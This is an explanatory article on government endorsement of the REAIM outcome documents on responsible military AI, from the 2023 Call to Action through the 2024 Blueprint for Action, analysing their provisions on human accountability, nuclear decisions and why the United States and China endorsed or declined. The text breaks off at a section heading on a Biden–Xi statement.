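# Government Endorsement of the REAIM Declarations on Military AI, from The Hague 2023 to A Coruña 2026

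## What the REAIM summits are and what it means to endorse their documents

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in February 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Governments, companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups attend, a mix that diplomats call multistakeholder. Each summit has ended with an outcome document, a short non-binding text that governments may endorse. Support grew between The Hague and Seoul, then fell in A Coruña, where neither the United States nor China endorsed the document.

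| Date | Place | Host | Co-hosts or partners | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 February 2023 | The Hague | Netherlands | South Korea | Call to Action |
| 9–10 September 2024 | Seoul | South Korea | Kenya, Netherlands, Singapore, United Kingdom | Blueprint for Action |
| 4–5 February 2026 | A Coruña | Spain | Netherlands, South Korea | Pathways to Action, or A Coruña Declaration |

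### Military AI beyond weapons

The governments behind REAIM considered many military uses of AI besides autonomous weapons, which are mostly what public argument about military AI concerns. These weapons can select and attack a target without a person approving each attack. The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) opens with a list of uses that includes command and control, intelligence, surveillance, training, information management and logistical support. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) gives a similar list, based on consultations with officials and experts that year. It includes electronic warfare, cyber operations, simulation, planning and predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it first.

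Much of this is uncontroversial. The hard cases lie in between, and the most important is the decision-support system, which is software that informs a human military decision. For example, an officer may have to choose which buildings in a town to strike. A program combines drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images to rank the buildings by how likely it is that fighters are using them. The program doesn't fire anything, and a person makes every decision. But if old data have pushed a school up to third place, and the officer has two minutes and forty more entries to get through, it is fair to ask how much of the decision is still the officer's.

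In the Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), the endorsing governments state that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors including training and fatigue. At the 2023 summit in The Hague, the Dutch hosts presented a related case in a fictional film about AI used for data analysis and surveillance. They showed it before the panel debates and used it to link the parts of the programme.

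### Why the Netherlands and South Korea started a new forum

The plan goes back to a motion that Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues tabled in the Dutch parliament on 24 April 2019 (*Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*). The eight members argued that new technology was producing weapons cheap and destructive enough to count as weapons of mass destruction, and that no non-proliferation treaty covered them. They wanted the government to press, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules. The motion mentions neither AI nor autonomy, although DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) described it as a demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons and dated it to 2021.

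The year 2021 probably comes from the government's reply. In October of that year the foreign minister told the lower house in a letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), that the cabinet would carry out the motion by holding a conference on military AI. The motion had demanded binding rules, but the minister sought "a concrete step" towards international agreements, within existing law. The minister also wanted to protect the country's technological lead and a level playing field for Dutch companies. Well before there was a text to endorse, the government widened the circle of like-minded countries, reasoning that broader support would make any agreement more effective.

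Government experts had for years been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and were still doing so in February 2026. Those talks covered only part of what the Dutch ministers wanted governments to discuss. A program that ranks targets, for example, is not a weapon, so it falls outside a mandate that covers only weapons. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022) defines the ministers' subject as the use of force together with the preparation and decision-making that lead up to it. The summit sessions later covered even more, and the draft timetable for A Coruña, *Program (Tentative)* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, included supply chains, personnel management and mine clearance.

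The talks also worked by consensus, so one country could block a decision. Van Dijk and Hammelburg (2022), two Dutch members of parliament, complained of this in a motion that urged the government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, outside the convention if necessary. The ministers did not want to use REAIM to seek a ban. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023), a set of written questions and answers, Hammelburg asked why the summit had not committed governments to one. The ministers replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to move the subject up the political agenda and contribute to stronger regulation in time. They added that states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is and whether a ban was needed. The ministers also doubted that a treaty would work without the major military powers, all of which belonged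 to the convention.

The Dutch government did not create REAIM to get around the consensus rule on weapons, although that rule was part of the frustration with the older talks. In its June 2023 letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), the government stated that REAIM was not an alternative platform for formal negotiations or decisions on weapons.

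Each government decides for itself whether to endorse a finished REAIM document, and no government can stop others from endorsing it. A government with objections can decline, so a host that wants many endorsements still has a reason to write text that reluctant governments can accept.

South Korea joined later than the phrase "joint initiative" suggests. The Dutch ministers told parliament in January 2023, in another letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), that they had approached Seoul and found it willing to co-host. In *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs grouped the second summit with the civilian AI Seoul Summit of the same year to support the country's claim to leadership in setting rules for AI.

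### How a summit works

The host country's foreign and defence ministries organise each summit together and start preparing months ahead. For The Hague, Dutch officials held expert meetings and consulted governments, companies, academics and campaign groups. For each of the two later summits, the organisers added five regional consultations. The 2024 consultations took place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. The 2025 consultations took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, some of them partly online, and the United States took part in the Geneva meeting (Afina 2026, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran the 2025 round. It took participants through a fictional scenario about buying and using military AI and asked governments why they had or had not endorsed the earlier documents.

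The summit lasts two days and, for most people there, is a conference with plenary panels, company demonstrations and dozens of smaller sessions (47 in Seoul). Outside organisations ran most of the smaller sessions in The Hague. Attendance is not entirely open. Participants register in advance, and Mahmoud Javadi and Michal Onderco, writing for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, mention that Iran complained of its exclusion from the first summit.

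Ministers and other government representatives have their own session. In Seoul, representatives of more than 90 states set out national positions at a ministerial roundtable, and the Blueprint was endorsed at the closing session that followed. The draft timetable for A Coruña gave the final statement half an hour, which is only enough time to announce a text that has already been negotiated.

Governments prepare the texts before the summits. By July 2022, seven months before The Hague, Dutch officials were already discussing the political outcome with a group of 17 countries. According to the June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Call to Action came out of consultations with a group of countries from all regions that had helped prepare the summit over a year and a half. The letter adds that the text also reflected conversations with business, academics and civil society. Those groups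 could comment and persuade, but the government consultations produced the text. According to Afina, South Korea similarly used the 2024 regional consultations as material for the Blueprint. The Pathways to Action describes this arrangement as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative".

At the first summit, the Dutch government also announced an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, and asked it for strategic advice on rules for military AI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies serves as its secretariat (HCSS, 2024). The commission reported in September 2025. Its recommendations do not bind the governments that draft the outcome documents, and in A Coruña those governments did no more than "take note" of them.

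On paper, support has been open to more parties than those that drafted the documents. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) closes by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide" to join. Under the Blueprint, states may "join" it, while companies, universities and others may "support and associate with" it. The Pathways to Action contains recommendations for everyone but no clause on joining. In practice, the lists that the hosts publish, and that everyone uses to count endorsements, are lists of states.

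### What an endorsement is

A government that endorses a REAIM outcome document makes a political statement of support for it. News reports often say that countries "signed" a REAIM declaration, which is misleading because signing a treaty has legal consequences. A state usually has to ratify a treaty before the full duties apply, but under the law of treaties its signature already obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. An endorsement of a REAIM text creates no legal obligation, needs no parliamentary approval and cannot be enforced in court.

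The REAIM documents are not legally binding, so a government can endorse them without adopting any of their recommendations. Their wording reflects this. Most points in the Call to Action begin with verbs such as "recognise", "invite" and "encourage". In the Blueprint, governments use the word "commit" only for further discussion, continued dialogue and cooperation on capacity-building. The Pathways to Action gives more practical detail. For example, it recommends testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) of a system before and during use. It also recommends confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as sharing policies or setting up crisis lines, that lower the risk of states misreading each other.

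Some passages refer to binding law, mainly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians. A state is bound by those rules through the treaties it has joined and through customary law, and its obligations are the same whether or not it endorses the documents.

None of the three texts requires governments to report on what they have done, assigns an inspector or secretariat to ask them, or penalizes them for doing nothing. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, made this its main criticism of the Seoul document, which came with neither guidance on implementation nor an institution to carry it out.

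The same commentary nevertheless considered the Blueprint an important step in building norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave, whether or not the law requires it. An endorsement puts a government's position on record, where allies, rivals and its own parliament can cite it. That is a modest burden, but some governments evidently want to avoid it, since a sizeable group has attended every summit without endorsing. A year later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) treated endorsements as an indicator of how far states would support limits on military AI. However, a missing name can mean disagreement with the text, a slow ministry or a decision to focus on the United Nations instead.

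REAIM endorsements are also easy to confuse with support for the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a separate US-led document launched on the last day of the summit in The Hague. That declaration is addressed only to states and has its own list of endorsing states.

### Why the count depends on the date

Governments can still endorse REAIM documents after the summits end. The Call to Action's invitation to join has no closing date, although Javadi and Onderco wrote that its endorsements, unlike those of the Political Declaration, were "not continuous". The Pathways to Action had 35 endorsers on the closing day of the Spanish summit and 40 when RSIS counted on 26 February 2026. By July, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' web page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which introduces the names with "As of today", listed 45.

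Another weakness of first-day figures is that they depend on how quickly officials can get an answer from their capitals and how quickly the host publishes the result. On the final day in Seoul, Lee reported for Reuters in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* that it was not yet clear how many of the 96 nations represented were endorsing the document. The South Korean ministry published its total two days later. Early press reports and later official lists can therefore give different numbers for the same document without either being wrong. Comparing A Coruña's closing-day figure with an older summit's final list exaggerates the fall in endorsements, so a sound comparison has to give the date of each count.

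## The Hague, February 2023: the Call to Action

The first REAIM summit opened on 15 February 2023 at the World Forum in The Hague. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part over two days. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, and Ukraine was already using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting in its war with Russia. Dutch ministers had told the lower house of parliament in July 2022 that they wanted to agree a joint agenda with as broad a group of countries as possible. Just before the summit, Reuters reported that it was unclear whether the governments attending would endorse even a weak statement of principles. In the end, 57 states endorsed the Call to Action, including the United States and China.

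### Who came, who stayed away and who did not endorse

Most participants saw only the open part of the summit, with its panels and company stands. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, speakers covered drone swarms, nuclear risks and harm to civilians, but talked most about how people and machines should work together and how much control people should keep. They disagreed on how firm that control had to be. Courthouse News reported that Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, said on the second day that "the human always has to make the decision", then added that there were exceptions. The AI researcher Stuart Russell doubted that the idea of responsible AI could prevent unethical military uses. Companies demonstrated robot dogs, and Amnesty International asked visitors to sign a petition against killer robots.

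On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, held a closed meeting. Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra admitted that of everyone at the conference, "we politicians know the least about AI" (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*).

Russia was absent because the organisers did not invite it. Sterling's (2023) Reuters report after the summit, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, gives the invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Reuters had reported the same beforehand, and Just Security confirms it. Russia therefore did not boycott the summit, and its absence from the list of endorsers is not a refusal. Ukraine did not attend either, and Sterling gives no reason. Dutch officials said they had invited China because it is a key player in technology, according to The Brussels Times' *International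 conference on the use of AI in the military*.

Hoekstra announced from the stage that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call, but the official list of the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. More than 20 governments sent a delegation but did not endorse the Call, including Israel, India, Brazil and South Africa. Three European Union members, Austria, Ireland and Hungary, are also missing from the list.

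Few of these governments seem to have explained themselves at the time. Courthouse News reported on the day that their reasons were unclear, and the Dutch ministers later told parliament only that some countries had not yet been able to join, for various reasons. Brazil, South Africa and Austria wanted a ban on autonomous weapons and may have seen the Call as a distraction. That would not explain Israel or India, neither of which was campaigning for a ban. Chile endorsed the Call even though it had written a proposal for rules on autonomous weapons with Brazil and Mexico in 2021, so a government could evidently support both.

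### What the 25 points contain

The Call to Action is four pages long and has a preamble and 25 numbered points. In the preamble, the governments stress that armed forces should use AI responsibly, in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security, stability and accountability. The first 16 points are mostly acknowledgements, for example that AI may reduce harm to civilians, that nobody can foresee all its effects, and that soldiers should understand the systems they use and the biases in the data. In point 10, the most detailed of these, the governments affirm that they should collect, share and delete data lawfully, and that checks on data quality should start in the design phase and include training data.

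In point 6, the main passage on human responsibility, the governments promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use AI. The promise concerns who answers for a decision, not who makes it. In the earlier example, an officer has two minutes to check a list of forty buildings that a program has ranked as targets. If the officer approves a strike on a school because the program placed it near the top, point 6 means that the officer or a superior must answer for it. Point 6 does not require that the officer had time to examine the evidence. A government could even field a weapon that picks its own targets and claim to comply, as long as a commander took responsibility for launching it.

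Many campaigners wanted a stronger standard, "meaningful human control", which concerns the decision itself. The Dutch ministers explained in written answers to Hammelburg that states had not agreed on what the phrase meant. Responsibility was easier to agree on because every army already has a chain of command.

In Point 12, which comes closer to the officer's difficulty, governments reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The last clause may be a warning that a tired or hurried person is a poor safeguard, so a commander should slow the process down or add staff. It may also be an allowance for weaker oversight when there is no time for more. Courthouse News took it as a caveat, much like General Vollmer's exceptions, but the wording supports either reading. The difference matters most in air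 defence and other fast operations, where people have the least time.

In point 8, on the pace of adoption, governments recognise that an army that adopts AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, may cause inadvertent harm. The warning about adopting too late is unusual in a document about restraint, since it gives governments a reason to move faster. It also reflects what defence ministries believed. The Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, said at the summit that AI was crucial to future armed forces and could limit casualties (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). But the governments did not specify how much testing is enough, or which risk should weigh more when the two conflict. The only action in point 8 is to exchange more lessons about reducing risk.

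The last nine points appear under the heading "Our call to action". Most are invitations to talk, train and do research, with separate points for universities and companies. In point 17, the governments commit to continuing the global dialogue. Point 19, the most practical of the nine, invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles for military AI. Anyone can check whether a government has published such a strategy, but most of the text can't be checked this way. Point 19 sets no deadline or minimum content, so a short statement of general intentions would satisfy it.

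Accepting the invitation in point 19 also meant much more work for some endorsers than for others. The US Department of Defense had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO had agreed its own in 2021, and Britain and France had national policies. These governments had already done this work. Countries without a policy would have to start from scratch.

### What the governments left out

The words "weapon", "nuclear" and "humanitarian" do not appear in the Call. It refers several times to international law in general but never to international humanitarian law. The closest passage is in point 2, on AI that could protect "civilians and civilian objects", a phrase from that law. The omission had no legal effect, since humanitarian law binds states anyway, but the governments did not take the opportunity to say how it applies when software helps to choose a target.

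Autonomous weapons and the military use of AI in the nuclear domain were both on the summit programme. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, ran one session on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law and, with the Swiss foreign ministry, another on AI in the nuclear domain. Other sessions covered AI in nuclear command and control. The organisers were therefore aware of both subjects, and the governments drafting the text probably avoided them because they divided possible endorsers. Mentioning autonomous weapons would have reopened the argument about a ban, which the Dutch government wanted to keep in the UN talks. Any sentence on nuclear forces would have needed the agreement of the United States, China, France and Britain, which are all nuclear powers and were on the final list of endorsers.

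The preamble to the Call to Action lists "unintended escalation" among the concerns that people have about military AI, but none of the numbered points includes a step to prevent it. Sterling reported complaints that the governments had not addressed the danger of AI escalating a conflict, which is a fair criticism as far as action goes.

### Why both the United States and China could endorse it

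Neither country's representative explained the endorsement in the remarks that news agencies reported. Their reasons have to be inferred by comparing what they said they wanted with what the text required of them.

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, spoke of an obligation to create "strong norms of responsible behavior" that would allow for changes in how armed forces use AI, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. A non-binding text suits that aim better than a treaty, which governments find hard to amend. Sterling noted that the United States and other powerful countries were reluctant to accept legal limits because they feared giving rivals an advantage. The Call contained no such limits, and point 8 acknowledged the fear of falling behind. Its vocabulary was familiar to American officials because, as Just Security points out, the United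 States had introduced the idea of responsible AI to the military field. Endorsing the Call required little beyond existing Pentagon policy.

China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, led his country's delegation and took a different position in his address to the ministers. According to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, Tan opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. He also wanted a stronger voice for developing countries and objected to man-made barriers in science and technology. This last objection was fairly clearly aimed at the United States, which had recently restricted China's access to advanced chips. These positions were not new. At a UN weapons review, China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, had already urged the great powers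 to show restraint, as the South China Morning Post reported, and CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) repeated Tan's point that China had submitted two proposals to the UN.

China got only part of this in the Call. Point 15 covers the interest of developing countries in sharing the benefits of military AI, and point 16 invites companies and academics to contribute to discussions "at the multilateral level". The Call does not name the United Nations or mention hegemony or technology barriers. But endorsing it required little of China, which did not have to disclose its military programmes, admit inspectors or give up any system.

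The drafters also left the word "responsible" undefined, so both governments could endorse the text without agreeing on what it meant. Jenkins used it to mean the kind of good practice the Pentagon had set out for itself, while for Tan it had more to do with restraint by the strongest military powers and a central role for the UN.

Javadi and Onderco, writing for the European Leadership Network, also suggested that China's endorsement was apparently easier to keep because the Call does not mention the Political Declaration, which the United States launched on the last day of the summit. That may be true, but they also describe the organisers as surprised by the American launch, and if so, the Call may simply have been finished by then. Hoekstra thanked the United States for its initiative in the closing speech, showing no wish to distance himself from it in public.

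### Criticism at the time and the hosts' reply

Critics objected that the Call to Action left "responsible" undefined. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that states could now develop military AI "any way they see fit as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), published by Opinio Juris the following month, made a similar point, observing that people who favour the term tend to assume that military AI is here to stay and that the remaining question is how to use it well. What "responsible" requires in practice was still open to debate, as had been apparent at the summit.

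RSIS (2023) called the Call broad and ambiguous for another reason: it covered everything from logistics to killer robots, although the capabilities of these systems differ widely. As a remedy that would not require a treaty, RSIS suggested that governments that had supported or helped to draft the Call could each write a national or regional plan for responsible military AI, and the second summit could then check their progress.

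Others objected that the text was not binding. Dorsey asked where the enforcement mechanism was and, in comments to Courthouse News, argued that the pledge added language that obscured the path to a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch called for negotiations on binding law, though its sharpest remarks were about the American declaration. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, also directed its sharpest remarks at that declaration. Its *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the American commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions. Just Security reports that the coalition also found the wider responsible-AI initiatives weak and lacking in political vision.

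Campaigners saw the omission of autonomous weapons as the Call's most obvious gap. Safe Ground, an Australian human rights organisation, complained in Gizmodo's *Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’* (2023) that the Call neither mentioned these weapons nor set any prohibition or duty concerning them. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding ban. Human Rights Watch sharply contrasted their statement with the Dutch and American initiatives.

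The Dutch ministers told Hammelburg in reply that broad support had to come first. They judged from the turnout that they had amply met their aims, and they considered the Call compatible with Dutch efforts to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and to regulate the rest. Dutch diplomats attended the Costa Rica conference, and the Netherlands had joined 70 countries in a UN statement on autonomous weapons in 2022. Officials reasoned the same way in an internal memo of April 2023, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), which advised that binding agreements on military AI make sense only if enough countries support them.

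Hoekstra gave a broader reason in his closing speech, saying that the work differed from traditional arms control and was "much more about risk management". In arms control, governments usually count, limit or ban particular weapons. Under risk management, they can build a system if they test it, supervise it and train its users. If that is the right model for military AI, the lack of a ban is not a serious flaw. But the Call was weak even as risk management, because it set no standard for testing or supervision.

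The argument from breadth is a good answer to the demand for a treaty. A ban agreed by countries without advanced military AI would not restrain the countries that have it, and in February 2023 there was no sign that the United States or China would accept one. The argument is a weaker answer to the charge of vagueness, because a voluntary text can be specific. The American declaration was also non-binding, but it had 12 fairly concrete guidelines, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. The hosts could have asked for more detail without asking for a treaty, but they might have lost some endorsers, perhaps China, and they chose not to take that risk at a first meeting.

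### A commission and a second summit

The Dutch government announced the Global Commission before deciding what form it would take. Hoekstra invited the audience to think about its structure, and in June the ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they were still settling its membership and task with South Korea. They wanted prominent people from politics, business, universities and civil society, with academic experts to support them. The commission was to raise awareness, clarify how to define AI in the military domain, and work out how countries could develop and use it responsibly and under what conditions they could govern it effectively. The governments had left much the same questions open in the Call.

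According to HCSS (2025), the commissioners first met in person in July 2024, 17 months after the announcement and two months before the Seoul summit. Governments therefore had to draft the second outcome document without the commission's conclusions.

South Korea announced at the end of the ministers' session that it would host the next summit. The Dutch foreign ministry expected the summit in late 2024 or early 2025, and hoped that governments would use it to take a further concrete step towards international norms. In their June letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the ministers explained that the Netherlands would meanwhile pay for regional workshops run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Officials would learn about the uses and risks of military AI and the law that already applied to it, and would then train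 their colleagues. The ministers also planned regional meetings to prepare the agenda for the South Korean summit, and promised to keep involving the countries that had not endorsed the Call.

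## Seoul, September 2024: the Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Governments followed the Call to Action from The Hague with the Blueprint for Action, which added provisions on weapons, nuclear forces and humanitarian law. Sixty-one states endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a delegation and spoke at the ministers' meeting but did not endorse the text.

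### Preparing the summit

South Korea and the Netherlands held the five regional consultations between February and June 2024, together with Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya, Chile and Costa Rica. Foreign and defence officials from 15 countries attended the first, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). Before each in-person meeting, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue ran a one-day forecasting exercise. Officials worked through problems such as buying surveillance AI from abroad or making a military decision quickly in a tense moment. In Santiago, governments widened the discussion to include policing, border security and organised crime.

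The organisers structured every consultation around the same six questions, including how humanitarian law applies to military AI and what the next step in governing it should be. Afina, who attended all five meetings, found broad agreement on six matters, all of which appear in the Blueprint. They include compliance with international law, human accountability and help for countries with less expertise. Governments disagreed about where the process should end, and the Blueprint leaves that open. Governments also told the organisers they wanted to move beyond principles and political commitments to putting responsible AI into practice, but the drafters met this request only in small part.

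On 1 August, South Korean officials briefed diplomats from about 90 countries on the programme and the expected results. *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, named only the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts, so Kenya and the United Kingdom seem to have joined in the last weeks before the summit. The three panel topics announced that day closely match the Blueprint's three section headings, which suggests that the drafters had already settled its structure.

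The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, according to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) lists the defence ministers of the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya among the heads of delegation, while Britain sent a senior defence official. The arms industry was also prominent. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reported that Lockheed Martin's chief digital and AI officer, Mike Baylor, warned on the opening panel that regulation was struggling to keep pace with the technology. Korean companies exhibited their products in the hotel lobby.

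### Weapons of mass destruction and nuclear decisions

The Blueprint has 20 points in three parts, on peace and security (points 1 to 6), responsible practice (7 to 12) and future governance (13 to 20). In a single introductory sentence, the endorsing governments "invite all stakeholders" to affirm, recognise or stress what follows, so even the firmest point is grammatically an invitation to agree.

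The first part begins with benefits and risks. The benefits in point 2 include using AI to verify compliance with arms control agreements, which public debate rarely covers. Point 3 lists arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. The Call had mentioned escalation only in its preamble.

In point 4, the governments name applications that may have a high impact and deserve particular policy attention. These are AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare (such as jamming an enemy's radar) and information operations, which aim to influence what people believe. The list partly answers RSIS's complaint that the Call was too broad, and it covers the program that ranks forty buildings for an officer to strike. But the governments wrote only that such applications "could include" these five. Apart from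 one clause on the use of force, they also set no stricter standard for them than for other military uses of AI, such as ordering spare parts.

In point 5, the governments stress the need to prevent AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. They also call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

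The words "informing" and "executing" make point 5 considerably broader. Suppose a satellite detects what may be a missile launch. Someone has to judge whether the signal is real, advisers have to present the options to a president, and crews have to receive and carry out any order. Under point 5, people should keep control over every critical step, as well as over the president's choice. Governments could still use AI in those steps, for example to sort the satellite data, as long as people stayed in control and involved.

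Press accounts made the sentence sound firmer than it is, since it contains neither a ban nor a promise. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) used the word "ban", and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* described a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". The drafters accommodated both nuclear powers and countries that want disarmament. The word "sovereign" leaves each nuclear power in charge of its own decisions, and a closing clause preserves the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. At least four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint: the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan.

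### Law, human responsibility and testing

In point 7, the governments affirm that armed forces must develop and use AI in accordance with international law, including humanitarian law, human rights law and the UN Charter, which governs when a state may use force. They added "as applicable", which leaves room for their long-standing disagreement about how far human rights law applies in war. A government that endorsed point 7 would find it harder to argue later that AI falls outside existing law.

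Point 9 lists conditions for responsible use, two of which concern the human role. In point 9(c), the governments state more firmly than in the Call that humans remain responsible and accountable, and that this "can never be transferred to machines". If the officer strikes a school because a program ranked it third, nobody in the chain of command can blame the program. But the governments did not settle which human is accountable for the strike. It might be the officer, the commander who gave the officer two minutes, or the official who bought a system with old data.

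Point 9(e) covers the decision to use force, which campaigners had found missing from the Call. Under it, armed forces need to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in developing, deploying and using AI, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". This is an advance on the Call, but a weak one, because each government can decide what is appropriate, and some might consider two minutes of human involvement enough. A measure that "relates to" control may also fall well short of ensuring it.

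Point 9(f) would help the officer more directly, because it says relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. An officer who could trace the school's ranking to an outdated record would have a reason to reject it. The governments add that work on explaining and tracing AI outputs has to continue, acknowledging that the technology did not yet reliably allow this.

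The Blueprint's language is weaker on practical measures. Point 10 mentions rigorous testing and evaluation, verification (checking that a system meets its specification), validation (checking that it does the job it is for), accreditation (formal approval for use), national oversight, continuous monitoring and training. But the governments commit only to further discussions and dialogue about developing such measures. According to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments governments should make. That description is generous, because the Blueprint states that risks need assessing but does not describe an assessment.

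In point 11 the governments encourage legal reviews, confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. RSIS pointed out that few countries have the capacity to do this, that the protocol prescribes no procedure, and that AI is harder to define than a physical weapon such as a missile. Developers can also retrain or update software after a review, so the version in use may differ from the one the lawyers approved. Encouraging better procedures was therefore useful, though the governments did not say what a review of AI should examine.

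Point 12 protects military research. The governments stress that efforts on responsible AI can run in parallel with research, development and experimentation, and "do not hamper" them. They state this as fact, although rigorous testing takes time and money and can delay a system. The Blueprint has no direct equivalent of the Call's warning against adopting AI too early, so it is the more permissive text on this question.

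The third part contains few specific commitments. The governments recognise that countries are at different stages of adopting AI and face different threats, and ask for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach". Point 19 lists related initiatives that the governments want to complement one another, including the US-led Political Declaration and several UN bodies. The phrase "autonomous weapons" appears only there, in the names of a UN expert group and a resolution.

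### Why China attended but did not endorse

China sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, brought Chinese experts and ran a session whose participants included the American AI company Anthropic (CISS, 2024). According to *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (Global Times, 2024), Ma asked major powers to use military AI prudently, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race. His remarks, which also recommended risk assessment and staff training, did not conflict with the Blueprint.

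The official Chinese account contains no reason for the refusal. The day after the summit, a television reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, about China's attendance. Mao replied that China had gone "upon invitation" and explained its principles, which other parties had "well recognized" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Neither the reporter nor Mao mentioned the Blueprint. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately reply to AFP. Global Times complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's decision, but did not give a reason for the decision.

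Outside analysts have mostly pointed to the nuclear sentence. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in 2026, states that this was China's main objection, though it quotes no Chinese official. GZERO Media noted at the time that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to commit to limits. The Call, which China endorsed, did not mention nuclear weapons, which supports this explanation.

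The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gave two other reasons. One was rivalry with the United States. American chip controls were already in place, and Beijing may have been wary of any framework that could further slow its military AI. This is hard to reconcile with the text itself, which is voluntary, explicitly protects research, and was endorsed by the United States. The other reason was a preference for rules made at the United Nations, where China had just sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building. That preference is well documented, but China had endorsed the Call even though it did not name the UN, and the Blueprint lists several UN bodies.

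Two other additions to the text may have mattered. Point 19 includes the Political Declaration, and Javadi and Onderco had suggested that China found the Call easier to endorse because it left out that American document. In point 6, the governments call for controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, and they protect equal access only for non-military uses. A government that had protested against technology barriers in The Hague could easily read this as support for export controls. Both suggestions are based only on the wording, as there is no reported Chinese complaint about either point.

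### The Biden–Xi statement in Lima

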